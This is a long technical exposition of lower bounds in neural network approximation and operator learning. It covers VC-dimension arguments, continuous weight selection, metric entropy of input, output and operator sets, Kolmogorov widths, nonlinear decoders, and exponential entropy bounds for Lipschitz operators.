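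The upper bound applies to activations made of finitely many polynomial pieces, such as the ReLU. At a fixed input, the output of such a network is a piecewise polynomial function of its weights. Computing it takes order M operations, so the number of pieces and the degree are at most exponential in M. By classical bounds on the signs of polynomials in M variables, m inputs then admit at most (Cm·2^{CM})^M sign patterns. Setting this equal to 2^m gives m of order M², the bound that Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995. Together the two estimates yield

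$$c\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}\;\le\;\mathrm{VCdim}\;\le\;C\,M^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\;\ge\;c'\,\varepsilon^{-d/(2s)}.$$

Bit extraction attains this bound, so M^{−2s/d} is the best possible rate for ReLU networks. If the depth L is limited, a sharper estimate of order ML log M replaces M². With ten layers, this raises the minimum in the 10,000-bit example from 100 weights to about 190.

The lower bound this method gives depends on the activation function. For the logistic function, the best upper bound on the VC dimension that Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk could use is of order M⁴, which gives only M ≥ cε^{−d/(4s)}. They do not know whether logistic networks can beat the ReLU rate. The three-parameter cosine network has infinite VC dimension, so the method gives no bound.

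Petersen and Voigtlaender point out that the original argument works only for the maximum norm, because a network with a small L^p error could have the wrong sign at the centre of every cell. The argument can be repaired by allowing a few wrong signs and choosing the test points well. If ε is a small enough multiple of n^{−s}, the network approximating the target with a given sign pattern has the wrong sign only on a small fraction of the total volume of the bumps. We can then shift the test points by the same amount in every cell so that, for at least half of all 2^{n^d} patterns, at most one eighth of the signs are wrong. Each sign pattern the network produces differs in at most n^d/8 places from at most 2^{0.55n^d} target patterns, so the architecture must produce at least about 2^{0.45n^d} patterns. The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds the number of patterns in terms of the VC dimension, which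 must therefore be at least a constant times n^d.

The bound M ≥ c'ε^{−d/(2s)} therefore also holds for errors in L^p with finite p. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* proves lower bounds of this kind from VC dimension and constructs networks that match them for all Sobolev and Besov balls that are compact in L^p.

Petersen and Voigtlaender prove a lower bound on depth for approximation in L^p by ReLU networks with arbitrary real weights. Along a line, a network with M weights and L layers has at most order M^L linear pieces, and approximating a curved function to accuracy ε takes order ε^{−1/2} pieces. A network with the classical number of weights, ε^{−d/s}, therefore needs at least about s/(2d) layers.

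### Parameters that depend continuously on the target

Another way to recover a lower bound is to keep exact real parameters but restrict how they depend on f. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli showed in 1989 that if the M parameters depend continuously on f, the worst-case error on a Sobolev ball is at least of order M^{−s/d}. This holds for any map from parameters to functions, so it covers every activation, including the super-expressive ones.

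The proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, by which every continuous map from the unit sphere of (M + 1)-dimensional space to M-dimensional space takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. The linear combinations with L² norm r of M + 1 bumps on a grid with n ≈ (M + 1)^{1/d} cells per side form a sphere. If r is a small enough multiple of n^{−s}, this sphere lies in the unit ball of H^s, by the same calculation as for the signed bumps. Applying the theorem to the map from functions to parameters gives a g on the sphere such that g and −g receive the same parameters. The model then gives both the same approximation, but they are 2r apart, so its error on at least one of them is at least r, which is of order M^{−s/d}.

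Any network that beats this rate must have weights that depend discontinuously on the target function. In bit extraction, this happens because the encoding weights take only finitely many values. *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (Yarotsky, 2017) had already found that dropping continuity gains at least a logarithmic factor for Lipschitz functions on an interval. The gain depends on the activation. For shallow networks with complex weights, *Optimal approximation using complex-valued neural networks* (2023) proves the rate m^{−k/(2n)} for functions of n complex variables with k derivatives, and shows that it is optimal when the weights depend continuously on the target. Without continuity, one activation improves the rate to m^{−k/(2n−1)}, but another, more natural one improves it by at most logarithmic factors.

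Lipschitz widths put the condition on the other map, the one from parameters to functions. The parameters lie in the unit ball of some norm on M-dimensional space, and the function may change by at most γ times the change in the parameters. The Lipschitz width of K is the smallest worst-case error over all such norms and maps. Rounding the parameters finely enough takes about M log₂(γ/ε) bits, so for a Sobolev ball

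$$M\log_2(\gamma/\varepsilon)\;\ge\;c\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}.$$

If γ grows at most polynomially in M, the inequality gives the same lower bound as for encodable weights. If γ is exponential in M, as for deep ReLU networks of fixed width with weights at most 1, the inequality allows the error rate M^{−2s/d}, which bit extraction attains. With three parameters, log₂ γ must be of order ε^{−d/s} to reach error ε. For any activation, γ therefore measures how much a model gains from precise parameters.

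### Stability in trained networks

Whether these conditions are reasonable depends on how training produces weights. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk do not study learning, but they suspect that the jumps would make their networks hard to train with gradient-based methods. If the activation is smooth and the random seed, data order and number of steps are fixed, each gradient step is a continuous function of the current weights and the data, so the final weights depend continuously on the training values of f. The theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli then applies, and no such procedure can achieve a worst-case error that decays faster than M^{−s/d}, even in exact arithmetic.

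The argument has several gaps. The derivative of the ReLU jumps, so a small change in the data can send training down a different path. Stopping rules and picking the best of several runs also break continuity. Good approximations don't naturally depend continuously on the target either. As Yarotsky notes in his 2018 paper, Kainen and others proved that the optimal weights generally depend discontinuously on the target, and many classical nonlinear methods choose a different basis for each function. He also notes that his very deep networks resemble residual networks, which engineers train successfully with dozens or hundreds of layers. But this resemblance is in the architecture, and it is not evidence that training finds weights that encode digits.

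*On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* reports that a 2025 variant of super-expressive networks with a trainable activation can be trained in practice. This is weak evidence that such networks escape the entropy bounds in practice, because a network of fixed size in 32-bit arithmetic can realise only finitely many functions, so no training method can make it arbitrarily accurate on a whole class.

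If the weights have fixed precision, the lower bound does not require a stability assumption. A 32-bit weight can store at most 20 base-3 digits, while the deep ReLU network in the example with d = 2, s = 1 and ε = 0.01 needs weights of about 100 bits. With the same constants, any fixed architecture with 32-bit weights needs at least 313 of them to store the 10,000 bits, regardless of how training chooses them.

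## What entropy counts in operator learning: inputs, outputs or maps

So far the targets were functions. In operator learning the target is a map between functions, and we can measure the metric entropy of three sets: the set K of inputs, the set G(K) of outputs G(u) with u in K, and the class 𝒜 of operators that the model must be able to approximate. To accuracy ε, it takes H(K; ε) bits to specify an input, H(G(K); ε) bits to specify an output, and H(𝒜; ε) bits to specify an operator.

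The parameters of a neural operator specify an operator. As in the counting argument for functions, Lanthaler encodes each G as the bit string of its best parameters, so if B bits are enough to approximate every G in 𝒜 to within ε, then B ≥ H(𝒜; ε). The distance between two operators is the worst-case or average error over the inputs, so K still affects this entropy. But the model does not have to store any input, because the user supplies u at evaluation.

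### Operator families indexed by functions

The entropy of a Sobolev ball gives a first lower bound for operators. Let V be the unit ball of H^s on a d-dimensional domain. For each v in V, let G_v be the constant map that returns v whatever the input. Two such operators are exactly as far apart as their outputs:

$$\sup_{u\in K}\|G_v(u)-G_w(u)\|=\|v-w\|.$$

Suppose the balls of radius ε around operators Φ₁, …, Φ_N cover the family, and let u₀ be any input in K. Every v then lies within ε of some function Φ_j(u₀), so the balls around these N functions cover V. Conversely, if balls of radius ε around v₁, …, v_N cover V, then the balls around the constant maps with these values cover the family. The family therefore has the same entropy as V, and any model that approximates all its members to within ε needs at least cε^{−d/s} bits.

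The same holds for the average error over any input distribution. In the argument, we replace Φ_j(u₀) with the mean of Φ_j(u) over that distribution, which is no farther from v than Φ_j(u) is on average.

Constant maps have Lipschitz constant 0, and a model can ignore the input when it approximates one. The bound only requires the model to be able to store one arbitrary output function. It also holds for every class that contains these maps, including all operators from K to V with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

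In the next example, the output depends on the input. Let M_a(u) = au with a in V, and suppose that K contains the constant function 1. Since M_a(1) = a, evaluating a cover of the family at the input 1 gives a cover of V, so the entropy is again at least H(V; ε). If all inputs satisfy |u| ≤ C, then au and bu differ by at most C‖a − b‖, so the entropy is at most H(V; ε/C), which has the same order ε^{−d/s}.

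The constant function need not belong to K. Suppose that some input u₀ and some c > 0 satisfy ‖G_v(u₀) − G_w(u₀)‖ ≥ c‖v − w‖ for all v and w in V. A packing of V at distance 3ε/c then becomes a packing of the operators at distance 3ε, so

$$H(\{G_v\};\varepsilon)\;\ge\;H(V;3\varepsilon/c).$$

For multiplication operators M_a u = au, a single input u₀ with |u₀| ≥ c > 0 on a small cube is enough to separate the operators if we use only functions a supported in that cube. Under the root mean squared error, the distance between M_a and M_b is a weighted L² norm of a − b, with weight at x equal to the mean of u(x)² over the inputs. The exponent stays d/s as long as this mean is bounded below by a positive constant on some cube.

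Differential equations produce such families too. In Darcy flow, −∇·(a∇u) = f, each source f defines an operator that sends the coefficient a to the solution u. If f ranges over the unit ball of H^s and K contains a = 1, then every smooth v that vanishes near the boundary and has H^{s+2} norm at most 1/d is the solution at a = 1 for the source f = −Δv. The family therefore has entropy at least of order ε^{−d/(s+2)}. The exponent is d/(s+2) rather than d/s because the solution has two more derivatives than the source.

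These algebraic bounds are weak in practice. For d = 2 and s = 1, the leading term of the entropy is about 0.057 ε^{−2} bits if the functions vanish at the boundary. The bound for constant maps would therefore rule out a model of 13 million bits, the size of Li and colleagues' two-dimensional FNO, only for errors below about 7 × 10^{−5}.

### A large output set does not require a large model

It is tempting to argue that a model of an operator whose outputs fill a Sobolev ball must be able to produce about 2^{H(G(K); ε)} different functions, and so needs at least H(G(K); ε) bits of parameters. The identity operator G(u) = u on K shows that this is false. Its output set is K itself, with entropy of order ε^{−d/s}, but an FNO with two channels and one ReLU layer represents it exactly:

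1. The lifting map sends u to the two channels (u, −u).
2. The hidden layer uses W = I, b = 0 and R = 0, so it only applies the ReLU and returns (max(u, 0), max(−u, 0)).
3. The last map subtracts the second channel from the first, which gives max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) = u.

The network has six nonzero weights, each 1 or −1, and has zero error for every input on every grid. The faulty argument is based on the number of outputs of a single model, but the coding theorem concerns the number of models. The information that distinguishes one output from another comes from the input, so the parameters do not have to contain it.

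The table compares the three entropies when K is the unit ball of H^s on the unit cube and s > d/2. It omits constants, and its output column refers to a single member of the class.

| Class of operators | Inputs K | Outputs G(K) | Operators 𝒜 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the identity | ε^{−d/s} | ε^{−d/s} | 0 |
| Constant maps u ↦ v, v in V | ε^{−d/s} | 0 | ε^{−d/s} |
| Multiplications u ↦ au, a in V | ε^{−d/s} | at most ε^{−d/s} | ε^{−d/s} |
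| All 1-Lipschitz maps from K to [−1, 1] | ε^{−d/s} | at most log(1/ε) | exponential in a power of 1/ε |

In the last row, a few bits name an output, but naming the operator takes an exponential number, as the next section shows.

This growth can also occur when the inputs have short descriptions. In Liu and Shen's example of a smooth operator that needs exponentially many weights, the inputs are the sequences whose j-th entry lies between 0 and j^{−α}, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any entry. For α = 2 and ε = 0.005, only the first nine entries need any bits, and 25 bits are enough to specify an input to within ε. If the operator has r continuous derivatives, the number of weights is at least exp(cε^{−γ}), where γ is slightly below 1/(r(α + 1)).

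### What the output set does bound

The entropy of G(K) limits how narrow a model can be at its narrowest point. Consider an encoder-decoder model, and let z be the vector of q numbers that enters the decoder D. Suppose that z always lies in [−R, R]^q and that D is L-Lipschitz:

$$\|D(z)-D(z')\|\;\le\;L\,\max_i|z_i-z_i'| .$$

Suppose also that the worst-case error on K is at most ε. We round the z_i as we rounded the parameters of a stable model, now with n = ⌈RL/ε⌉ equal intervals for each, which changes the output by at most ε. Every function in G(K) then lies within 2ε of one of the n^q functions that D produces from rounded vectors. So N(G(K); 2ε) ≤ n^q, and if RL > ε,

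$$q\;\ge\;\frac{H(G(K);2\varepsilon)}{\log_2\lceil RL/\varepsilon\rceil}.$$

*Lipschitz widths* contains the covering step as a general lemma about Lipschitz maps between normed spaces. The bound concerns a single operator and holds for any encoder and any network before the decoder.

When G is the identity and K is the set of functions with f(0) = 0 and slope at most 1, the entropy of G(K) in the maximum norm is known exactly. At ε = 0.01 it is H(G(K); 0.02) = 49 bits. A decoder with R = L = 1 therefore needs q ≥ 49/log₂ 100 ≈ 7.4, so at least eight coordinates. Linear interpolation between 50 function values is a decoder of this kind and attains accuracy 0.01.

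Fewer coordinates are enough if the decoder may have a larger Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz widths* cuts [−1, 1]^q into 2^{kq} small cubes and assigns to each cube the function at the centre of one ball from a cover. The decoder returns this function at the cube's midpoint and scales it linearly to zero at the cube's boundary. Its Lipschitz constant is 2^k times the radius of the set, and it reaches the accuracy that kq bits permit. The set in our example has radius 1 and needs 99 bits at ε = 0.01, so eight coordinates with k = 13 are enough, and the Lipschitz constant is L = 8,192.

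Without any limit on L, one coordinate is enough for every compact set, because the decoder can follow a path through the centres of a cover. In the example there are 2^99 centres, and the path has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2^99 − 1. By the bound above, any decoder with one coordinate and R = 1 needs L to be at least about 5.6 × 10^12. As with real parameters, a small number of coordinates is informative only when their precision is also given.

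The FNO in the identity example has no fixed latent dimension, because its hidden state consists of functions. On a grid of J points with c channels, that state is cJ numbers. The bound then applies with q = cJ, so the grid must become finer as ε decreases, while the number of weights stays the same.

### Linear decoders and Kolmogorov widths

For the linear decoders of DeepONet and PCA-Net there is a bound that does not involve R or L. The Kolmogorov width of a compact set S is

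$$d_q(S)=\inf_{\dim V_q\le q}\;\sup_{f\in S}\;\inf_{g\in V_q}\|f-g\| ,$$

the smallest worst-case error with which a q-dimensional linear space approximates S. Seidman, Kissas and colleagues, in *NOMAD*, observe that a model with a linear decoder has a worst-case error of at least d_q(G(K)), whatever its encoder and network. The error at u is at least the distance from G(u) to the q-dimensional space V_q that contains all outputs of the model, and the supremum over u is at least the width.

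For the average error, principal component analysis replaces the width. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance operator 𝔼[G(u) ⊗ G(u)] of the outputs. Lanthaler (2023), in *Operator learning with PCA-Net*, states that every PCA-Net with q output components satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G(u)-\Phi(u)\|^2\;\ge\;\sum_{j>q}\lambda_j .$$

The network must have at least q nonzero weights, since each output component needs one. Finding q principal directions also takes at least q training pairs, because N samples give a covariance matrix of rank at most N. If the sum of the remaining eigenvalues decays only like 1/log q, then the latent dimension, network size and training set size must all grow exponentially in the inverse of the mean squared error. This cannot happen if the outputs are smooth enough that the mean square of their H^s norm is finite, because keeping the lowest q frequencies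 shows that the sum is then at most of order q^{−2s/d}.

Thus a large output set can force a PCA-Net to have many weights, even for a single operator. But these weights need not contain information about the target. If the target is the identity operator and the PCA-Net uses the same basis for inputs and outputs, its network can be the q × q identity matrix, whose q nonzero entries all equal 1. An FNO doesn't need these q weights because it applies the same small matrix at every point x.

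The constant maps show the opposite effect. For G(u) = v, the only principal direction is v itself, so a PCA-Net with q = 1 is exact and its network only has to return the norm of v. All other information about v is in the basis function, which the method computes from the training outputs. The lower bound of order ε^{−d/s} bits therefore holds only if B includes the stored basis.

### Step functions: few bits, many dimensions

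Entropy and width can lead to very different conclusions about the same output set. Consider the transport equation ∂_t u + a∂_x u = 0 with u = 1 for x ≤ 0 and u = 0 for x > 0 at time 0. At time 1 the step has moved to x = a. For speeds 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, the operator that maps a to the solution on [0, 1] at time 1 outputs the function S_a that equals 1 on [0, a] and 0 elsewhere. The L² distance between S_a and S_b is |a − b|^{1/2}.

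At ε = 0.01, every S_a lies within 0.01 of one of the steps at a = 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0005, ..., so 5,000 balls (12.3 bits) cover the set. Allowing centres outside the set halves the number of balls to 2,500, which reduces the entropy by one bit. Each centre can be a function that equals 1 up to some point, 1/2 on the next 0.0004 and 0 afterwards, because this function is within 0.01 of every step that ends in the interval where it equals 1/2. No cover has fewer than 2,500 balls, because two steps in the same ball are at most 0.02 apart and their endpoints are therefore at most 0.0004 apart.

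To find the dimension that a linear space needs, let a be uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. The covariance operator has the kernel 𝔼[S_a(x)S_a(y)] = 1 − max(x, y), the same as for Brownian motion run backwards. Its eigenvalues are 1/((j − ½)²π²), so any q-dimensional space leaves a mean squared error of at least

$$\sum_{j>q}\frac{1}{(j-\frac12)^2\pi^2}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\pi^2 q}.$$

This falls to 0.01² only at q = 1,014, so a linear decoder needs at least 1,014 dimensions. Even in the worst case, 1,015 dimensions are enough, because the span of the constant function and of sin(kπx) and cos(kπx) for the first 507 odd numbers k approximates every S_a to within 0.01.

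| Accuracy ε | Balls in the best cover | Bits | Least dimension of a linear space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 4.6 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 11.3 | 1,014 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 17.9 | 101,322 |

By Lanthaler's bound, a PCA-Net for this operator needs at least 1,014 each of output components, nonzero weights and training pairs to reach a root mean squared error of 0.01, even though each input is a single number.

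The gap can hardly be larger, because the least dimension never exceeds the covering number and is about 40 per cent of it for the step functions. The upper bound holds because, as Liu and Shen note, the centres of a cover by N balls span a linear space of dimension at most N, which approximates the set equally well.

### Carl's inequality

In the other direction, a set that low-dimensional linear spaces approximate well cannot have large entropy. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2022), in *On the entropy numbers and the Kolmogorov widths*, state the classical result, Carl's inequality, as follows. For every r > 0 there is a constant C(r) such that for every compact set S and all n,

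$$\max_{1\le k\le n}k^r\,\varepsilon_k(S)\;\le\;C(r)\max_{1\le m\le n}m^r\,d_{m-1}(S).$$

If the widths decay at least as fast as q^{−r}, the entropy numbers ε_m therefore decay at least as fast as m^{−r}. An estimate at a single scale almost proves this. Liu and Shen choose a q-dimensional space that approximates S to within η and cover a ball in this space to accuracy δ. If S lies in a ball of radius ρ, this gives

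$$N(S;\eta+\delta)\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac{2(\rho+\eta)}{\delta}\Big)^q .$$

With η and δ of order q^{−r}, each dimension takes about r log₂ q bits, which leaves a logarithmic factor in the entropy numbers. We can remove this factor as we did for the Sobolev ball. We approximate f by functions f_j from spaces of dimension 2^j. The difference f_{j+1} − f_j lies in a space of dimension at most 3 · 2^j and has norm of order 2^{−jr}. We can then allot bits to the differences by level so that the total number of bits is proportional to the dimension of the finest level.

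The entropy numbers of a Sobolev ball are of order m^{−s/d}, so Carl's inequality implies that its widths cannot decay like q^{−a} for any a > s/d. If G(K) contains a Sobolev ball, the latent dimension of a model with a linear decoder is therefore at least of order ε^{−d/s}, up to factors smaller than any power of 1/ε. For linear decoders, this improves on the bound for Lipschitz decoders because it requires no limits on R or L.

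Shallow networks whose inner weights are fixed in advance have the same limitation, since training only chooses coefficients in a linear space. Mao, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Convergence of Least Squares Methods for PDEs on R^d*, use such networks with J neurons and the activation max(t, 0)^k to solve differential equations. For solutions of smoothness σ = (d + 2k + 1)/2, with errors measured in a norm that includes S derivatives, they obtain the rate J^{−(σ−S)/d} up to logarithmic factors. From the Kolmogorov widths of Sobolev classes, they conclude that no other fixed inner weights or way of computing the coefficients would improve this exponent for the whole class.

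### Nonlinear decoders

For the step functions, a decoder that is nonlinear in its latent variable needs only one coordinate, a itself. With w = 0.0012, the two-neuron network

$$Q(a,x)=\frac{\max(a-x+w/2,\,0)-\max(a-x-w/2,\,0)}{w}$$

falls from 1 to 0 along a ramp of width w around x = a. Its L² distance from S_a is at most √(w/12) = 0.01. The encoder can be linear, because the integral of S_a is a.

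This is the design that Seidman and colleagues propose for operators under the name NOMAD, short for nonlinear manifold decoder. As *Nonlocality and Nonlinearity Implies Universality in Operator Learning* (2023) describes it, NOMAD keeps the encoder ℓ and the branch network β of a DeepONet but replaces the linear combination of trunk functions by a network that reads the latent vector and the point x together:

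$$\Phi(u)(x)=Q\big(\beta(\ell(u)),\,x\big).$$

Seidman and colleagues illustrate the problem with the operator that integrates u(x) = 2πt cos(2πtx) from 0 to x. Its outputs, sin(2πtx), form a curve with one parameter t, but principal component analysis of them gives about 20 eigenvalues of similar size. In experiments on transport and wave propagation, NOMAD matched or exceeded the accuracy of models with linear decoders, with far fewer latent dimensions and trainable parameters. *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems* (2026) reports a similar theoretical result by Cohen, Farhat, Maday and Somacal. For step functions transported over time, a fixed number of linear measurements followed by a nonlinear decoder gives errors that decay faster than those of any linear method.

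A nonlinear decoder can still be subject to the width bound. *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (2025) considers decoders that compute N coefficients nonlinearly from q latent variables and use them to combine N fixed functions. Their outputs lie in an N-dimensional linear space, so the worst-case error is at least d_N(G(K)). For the step functions, such a decoder can have q = 1, but N must still be at least 1,014. NOMAD avoids this bound because Q takes x as an input together with the latent variables.

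A decoder can also switch between several linear spaces. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk study the error of approximating each f from the best of N linear spaces of dimension n. If the set lies in a Hilbert space and its largest norm is 1, a single decoder with Lipschitz constant 3 and n + ⌈log₂ N⌉ coordinates has an error no larger than this. The extra coordinates encode the choice of space. At ε = 0.01, the 2,500 ball centres for the step functions span 2,500 lines, so n = 1 and N = 2,500. A decoder with Lipschitz constant 3 therefore needs at most 13 coordinates, while a linear decoder needs 1,014.

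Carl's inequality holds for nonlinear methods if they are stable. *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020) defines the stable manifold width as the smallest worst-case error achievable when the encoder and decoder both have Lipschitz constants of at most γ. If this width decays like n^{−r}, the entropy numbers must decay at least as fast. No such inequality holds when the maps only have to be continuous. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) notes that Lipschitz encoder-decoder pairs that achieve the optimal error are generally difficult to construct.

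A model with a small latent dimension can therefore still be large. *Performance bounds for Reduced Order Models with Application to Parametric Transport* (2023) points out that, for a differential equation with n parameters, the solution map together with a map that recovers the parameters from the solution often gives a manifold width of zero. The width does not include the memory or computation these maps require, and a neural operator has to learn the solution map. Liu and Shen note the same limitation in their own parameter counts, which cover only the network between the encoder and the decoder. They therefore restrict the encoder and decoder to bounded linear maps, so that the network contains all of the nonlinearity.

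## Lipschitz operators: entropy exponential in the inverse accuracy

A narrow latent space does not limit the size of the network that acts on it. To bound that size, we need the entropy of a class of target operators. A common assumption about the target is that it is Lipschitz, as the solution map of Darcy flow is. Let K be a compact set of input functions with distance ‖u − v‖, and let Lip₁(K) be the class of all maps G from K to the real numbers with

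$$|G(u)|\le 1\quad\text{and}\quad|G(u)-G(v)|\le\|u-v\|\qquad\text{for all }u,v\in K.$$

The distance between two such operators is their largest difference on K. For ε ≤ 1/3, Lanthaler proves that

$$H(\mathrm{Lip}_1(K);\varepsilon)\;\ge\;N(K;6\varepsilon)=2^{H(K;6\varepsilon)}.$$

The left side is a number of bits, but the right side is the covering number of the inputs, not its logarithm. If it takes 30 bits to specify an input to accuracy 6ε, it takes at least a billion bits to specify an operator to accuracy ε.

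### One bit for every distinguishable input

Choose as many points u₁, …, u_n in K as possible with pairwise distances of at least 6ε. Since a covering number is at most the packing number at the same distance, n ≥ N(K; 6ε). Over each point, place a hat of height 3ε:

$$\psi_j(u)=\max\big(3\varepsilon-\|u-u_j\|,\,0\big).$$

Each hat has Lipschitz constant 1, and at most one hat is nonzero at any input. Switching the hats on or off independently gives 2^n operators G_σ = Σ σ_j ψ_j, with each σ_j equal to 0 or 1.

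All of these functions belong to Lip₁(K). Their values lie between 0 and 3ε ≤ 1. If u and v lie under different hats, the values at u and v are each at most ‖u − v‖, because each point lies outside the other's hat. Both values are non-negative, so they differ by at most ‖u − v‖.

Any two different patterns differ at some hat j, so their operators differ by 3ε at u_j. The 2^n operators are therefore at pairwise distance at least 3ε, and no ball of radius ε contains two of them. Covering them takes at least 2^n such balls, and taking logarithms gives H(Lip₁(K); ε) ≥ n ≥ N(K; 6ε).

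The factor 6 is not the best possible. If the hats have signs +1 and −1 and a height h slightly above ε, two different patterns differ by 2h > 2ε at some point. The triangle inequality shows that the signed sums still have Lipschitz constant 1 if the points are at least 2h apart. Hence

$$H(\mathrm{Lip}_1(K);\varepsilon)\;\ge\;M(K;2h)\;\ge\;N(K;2h)\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon<h\le1,$$

so any factor above 2 works in place of 6.

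When K is a cube in n-dimensional space, the inequality gives a lower bound of order ε^{−n}, which is Kolmogorov's exponent for Lipschitz functions of n variables. When K is a set of functions, the number of coordinates that matter itself grows as ε shrinks. For the unit ball of H^s on a d-dimensional domain, with distances in L², the entropy of K is at least c₁ε^{−d/s}, so

$$H(\mathrm{Lip}_1(K);\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\exp\big(c\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}\big).$$

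Every quantised model that approximates all of Lip₁(K) to within ε needs at least this many bits, whatever its architecture and activation. The same bound holds for a ball of W^{s,p} with distances in L^p and for a Hölder ball with distances in the maximum norm. If the operators are Lipschitz only with respect to a stronger norm that includes t < s derivatives of the input, the class is larger and the exponent rises to d/(s − t).

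A lookup table shows that the exponent d/s is correct. The table stores G, rounded to within ε/2, at points of K chosen so that every input lies within ε/2 of one of them. The decoder returns the stored value at the nearest point, with an error of at most ε. Each entry takes about log₂(2/ε) bits, and for a Sobolev ball there are at most exp(Cε^{−d/s}) entries. Apart from the constant in the exponent, no model that approximates the whole class to accuracy ε can be smaller than this table.

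Standard networks come close to this lower bound. According to *Multiple Neural Operators Achieve Near-Optimal Rates for Multi-Task Learning* (Weihs and Schaeffer, 2026), DeepONets with exp(C log(1/ε) ε^{−d}) parameters can approximate Lipschitz operators on Lipschitz functions of d variables to accuracy ε.

The constant in the exponent matters a great deal. Let K again be the functions on [0,1] with f(0) = 0 and slope at most 1, with distances in the maximum norm. An earlier section constructed 2^{⌈1/ε⌉−1} functions in this set that are pairwise more than 2ε apart. Signed hats over them give

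$$H(\mathrm{Lip}_1(K);\varepsilon)\;\ge\;2^{\lceil 1/\varepsilon\rceil-1}.$$

At ε = 0.01, encoding an input takes 99 bits and encoding an operator takes at least 2^99 ≈ 6 × 10^29 bits. With the factor 6, the bound at the same accuracy is 2^16 = 65,536 bits.

### A test for a model of given size

A model with 2 million 32-bit weights takes up 6.4 × 10^7 bits. It can approximate every operator in Lip₁(K) to within ε only if 6.4 × 10^7 balls of radius 6ε cover K. Equivalently, the entropy of the input set K at accuracy 6ε must be at most 25.9 bits.

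For functions with slope at most 1, this test rules out errors below 1/156, or about 0.0064. The sharper bound from signed hats rules out errors below 1/26. The table shows that the limit changes little with size.

| 32-bit weights | Bits | Smallest worst-case error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 6.4 × 10^7 | 1/26 ≈ 0.038 |
| 2 billion | 6.4 × 10^10 | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 |
| 2 trillion | 6.4 × 10^13 | 1/46 ≈ 0.022 |

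Making the model a thousand times larger adds ten to 1/ε.

In a two-dimensional example, K is the set of functions on the unit square that vanish on the boundary and have H¹ norm at most 1, with distances measured in L². Comparing volumes, as we did for the biharmonic example, shows that 6.4 × 10^7 balls can cover K only if their radius is at least 0.040. The model's worst-case error on Lip₁(K) is therefore at least 0.0067 by Lanthaler's inequality and at least 0.020 by the version with signed hats. Every function in K has L² norm at most 0.22, so a model that returns G(0) for every input has an error of at most 0.22. If the inputs may have H¹ norms up to 10, the lower bound on the error rises from 0.020 to 0.2.

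The test concerns the whole class, so a model with 2 million weights may still approximate to within 0.001 the one solution operator an engineer needs.

### Average error

Lanthaler proves an exponential bound for the average error too. The inputs now come from a whole Hilbert space X with an orthonormal basis e₁, e₂, …, and have the form

$$u=\sum_{j\ge1}\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,Z_j\,e_j .$$

The Z_j are independent random numbers with mean square 1 and probability densities bounded by a constant L, and the λ_j decrease and have a finite sum. Gaussian random functions with mean zero are of this form, and √λ_j is then the standard deviation of the j-th coordinate. If √λ_j is at least of order j^{−α}, every model that approximates all of Lip₁(X) to within ε in the L^p(μ) error needs at least

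$$\exp\big(c\,\varepsilon^{-1/(\alpha+1)}\big)$$

bits, for every finite p ≥ 1.

The proof constructs copies of finite-dimensional function classes inside Lip₁(X). Let F_j be the cumulative distribution function of Z_j, so F_j(Z_j) is uniform on [0,1]. For an input u with coordinates u_j, let h_d(u) = (F_1(u_1/√λ_1), …, F_d(u_d/√λ_d)).

This map sends a random input to a uniformly distributed point of the cube [0,1]^d. Every function f on the cube gives an operator G_f(u) = f(h_d(u)), and the L^p(μ) distance between G_f and G_g therefore equals the L^p distance between f and g.

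The slope of F_j is at most L, so h_d has Lipschitz constant at most L/√λ_d if we measure distances in the cube by the largest coordinate difference. If f has Lipschitz constant 1, multiplying G_f by √λ_d/L gives an operator with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The centre of a covering ball may depend on coordinates beyond the d-th, but averaging it over those coordinates does not increase its distance from any G_f. The entropy of Lip₁(X) at accuracy ε is therefore at least the entropy of Lip₁([0,1]^d) at accuracy Lε/√λ_d.

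It remains to bound the entropy of Lip₁([0,1]^d) in the L¹ distance, which is the smallest of the L^p distances. Cut the cube into n^d cells. In each cell place a bump that equals the distance to the cell's boundary, capped at 1/(2(d+1)n), and give it a sign. In high dimensions most of a cell's volume lies close to its boundary, so the cap has to be this low for the bump to reach its full height on a fixed share of the volume, at least 1/e. As for the Sobolev ball, we keep at least 2^{n^d/8} sign patterns that differ pairwise in a quarter of the cells or more. The corresponding functions are at least 1/(8edn) apart. Taking n as large as 3ε ≤ 1/(8edn) allows gives

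$$H(\mathrm{Lip}_1([0,1]^d);\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\frac18\Big(\frac{1}{48\,e\,d\,\varepsilon}\Big)^d\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon\le\frac1{24\,e\,d}.$$

Lanthaler's printed proof has 8 in place of 48 because one step wrongly bounds the packing number at distance ε from below by the packing number at a smaller distance, which is at least as large. In two or more dimensions, the printed bump is also nonzero on some faces of its cell, so neighbouring bumps with opposite signs would produce a jump. Using the distance to the cell's boundary as the bump avoids this. Neither correction changes the form of the bound, and replacing 8 with 48 affects only the constant c in the final exponent.

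Combining the two steps and using √λ_d ≥ c d^{−α}, we get

$$H(\mathrm{Lip}_1(X);\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\frac18\Big(\frac{C}{d^{\,\alpha+1}\,\varepsilon}\Big)^d .$$

For fixed d, this bound is only a power of 1/ε, so we let d grow as ε shrinks. We take the largest d for which the bracket is at least e². This d is of order ε^{−1/(α+1)}, and the entropy is at least e^{2d}/8, so it grows at least exponentially in ε^{−1/(α+1)}. The factor d^α comes from the shrinking coordinates, and the extra factor d comes from the low bumps.

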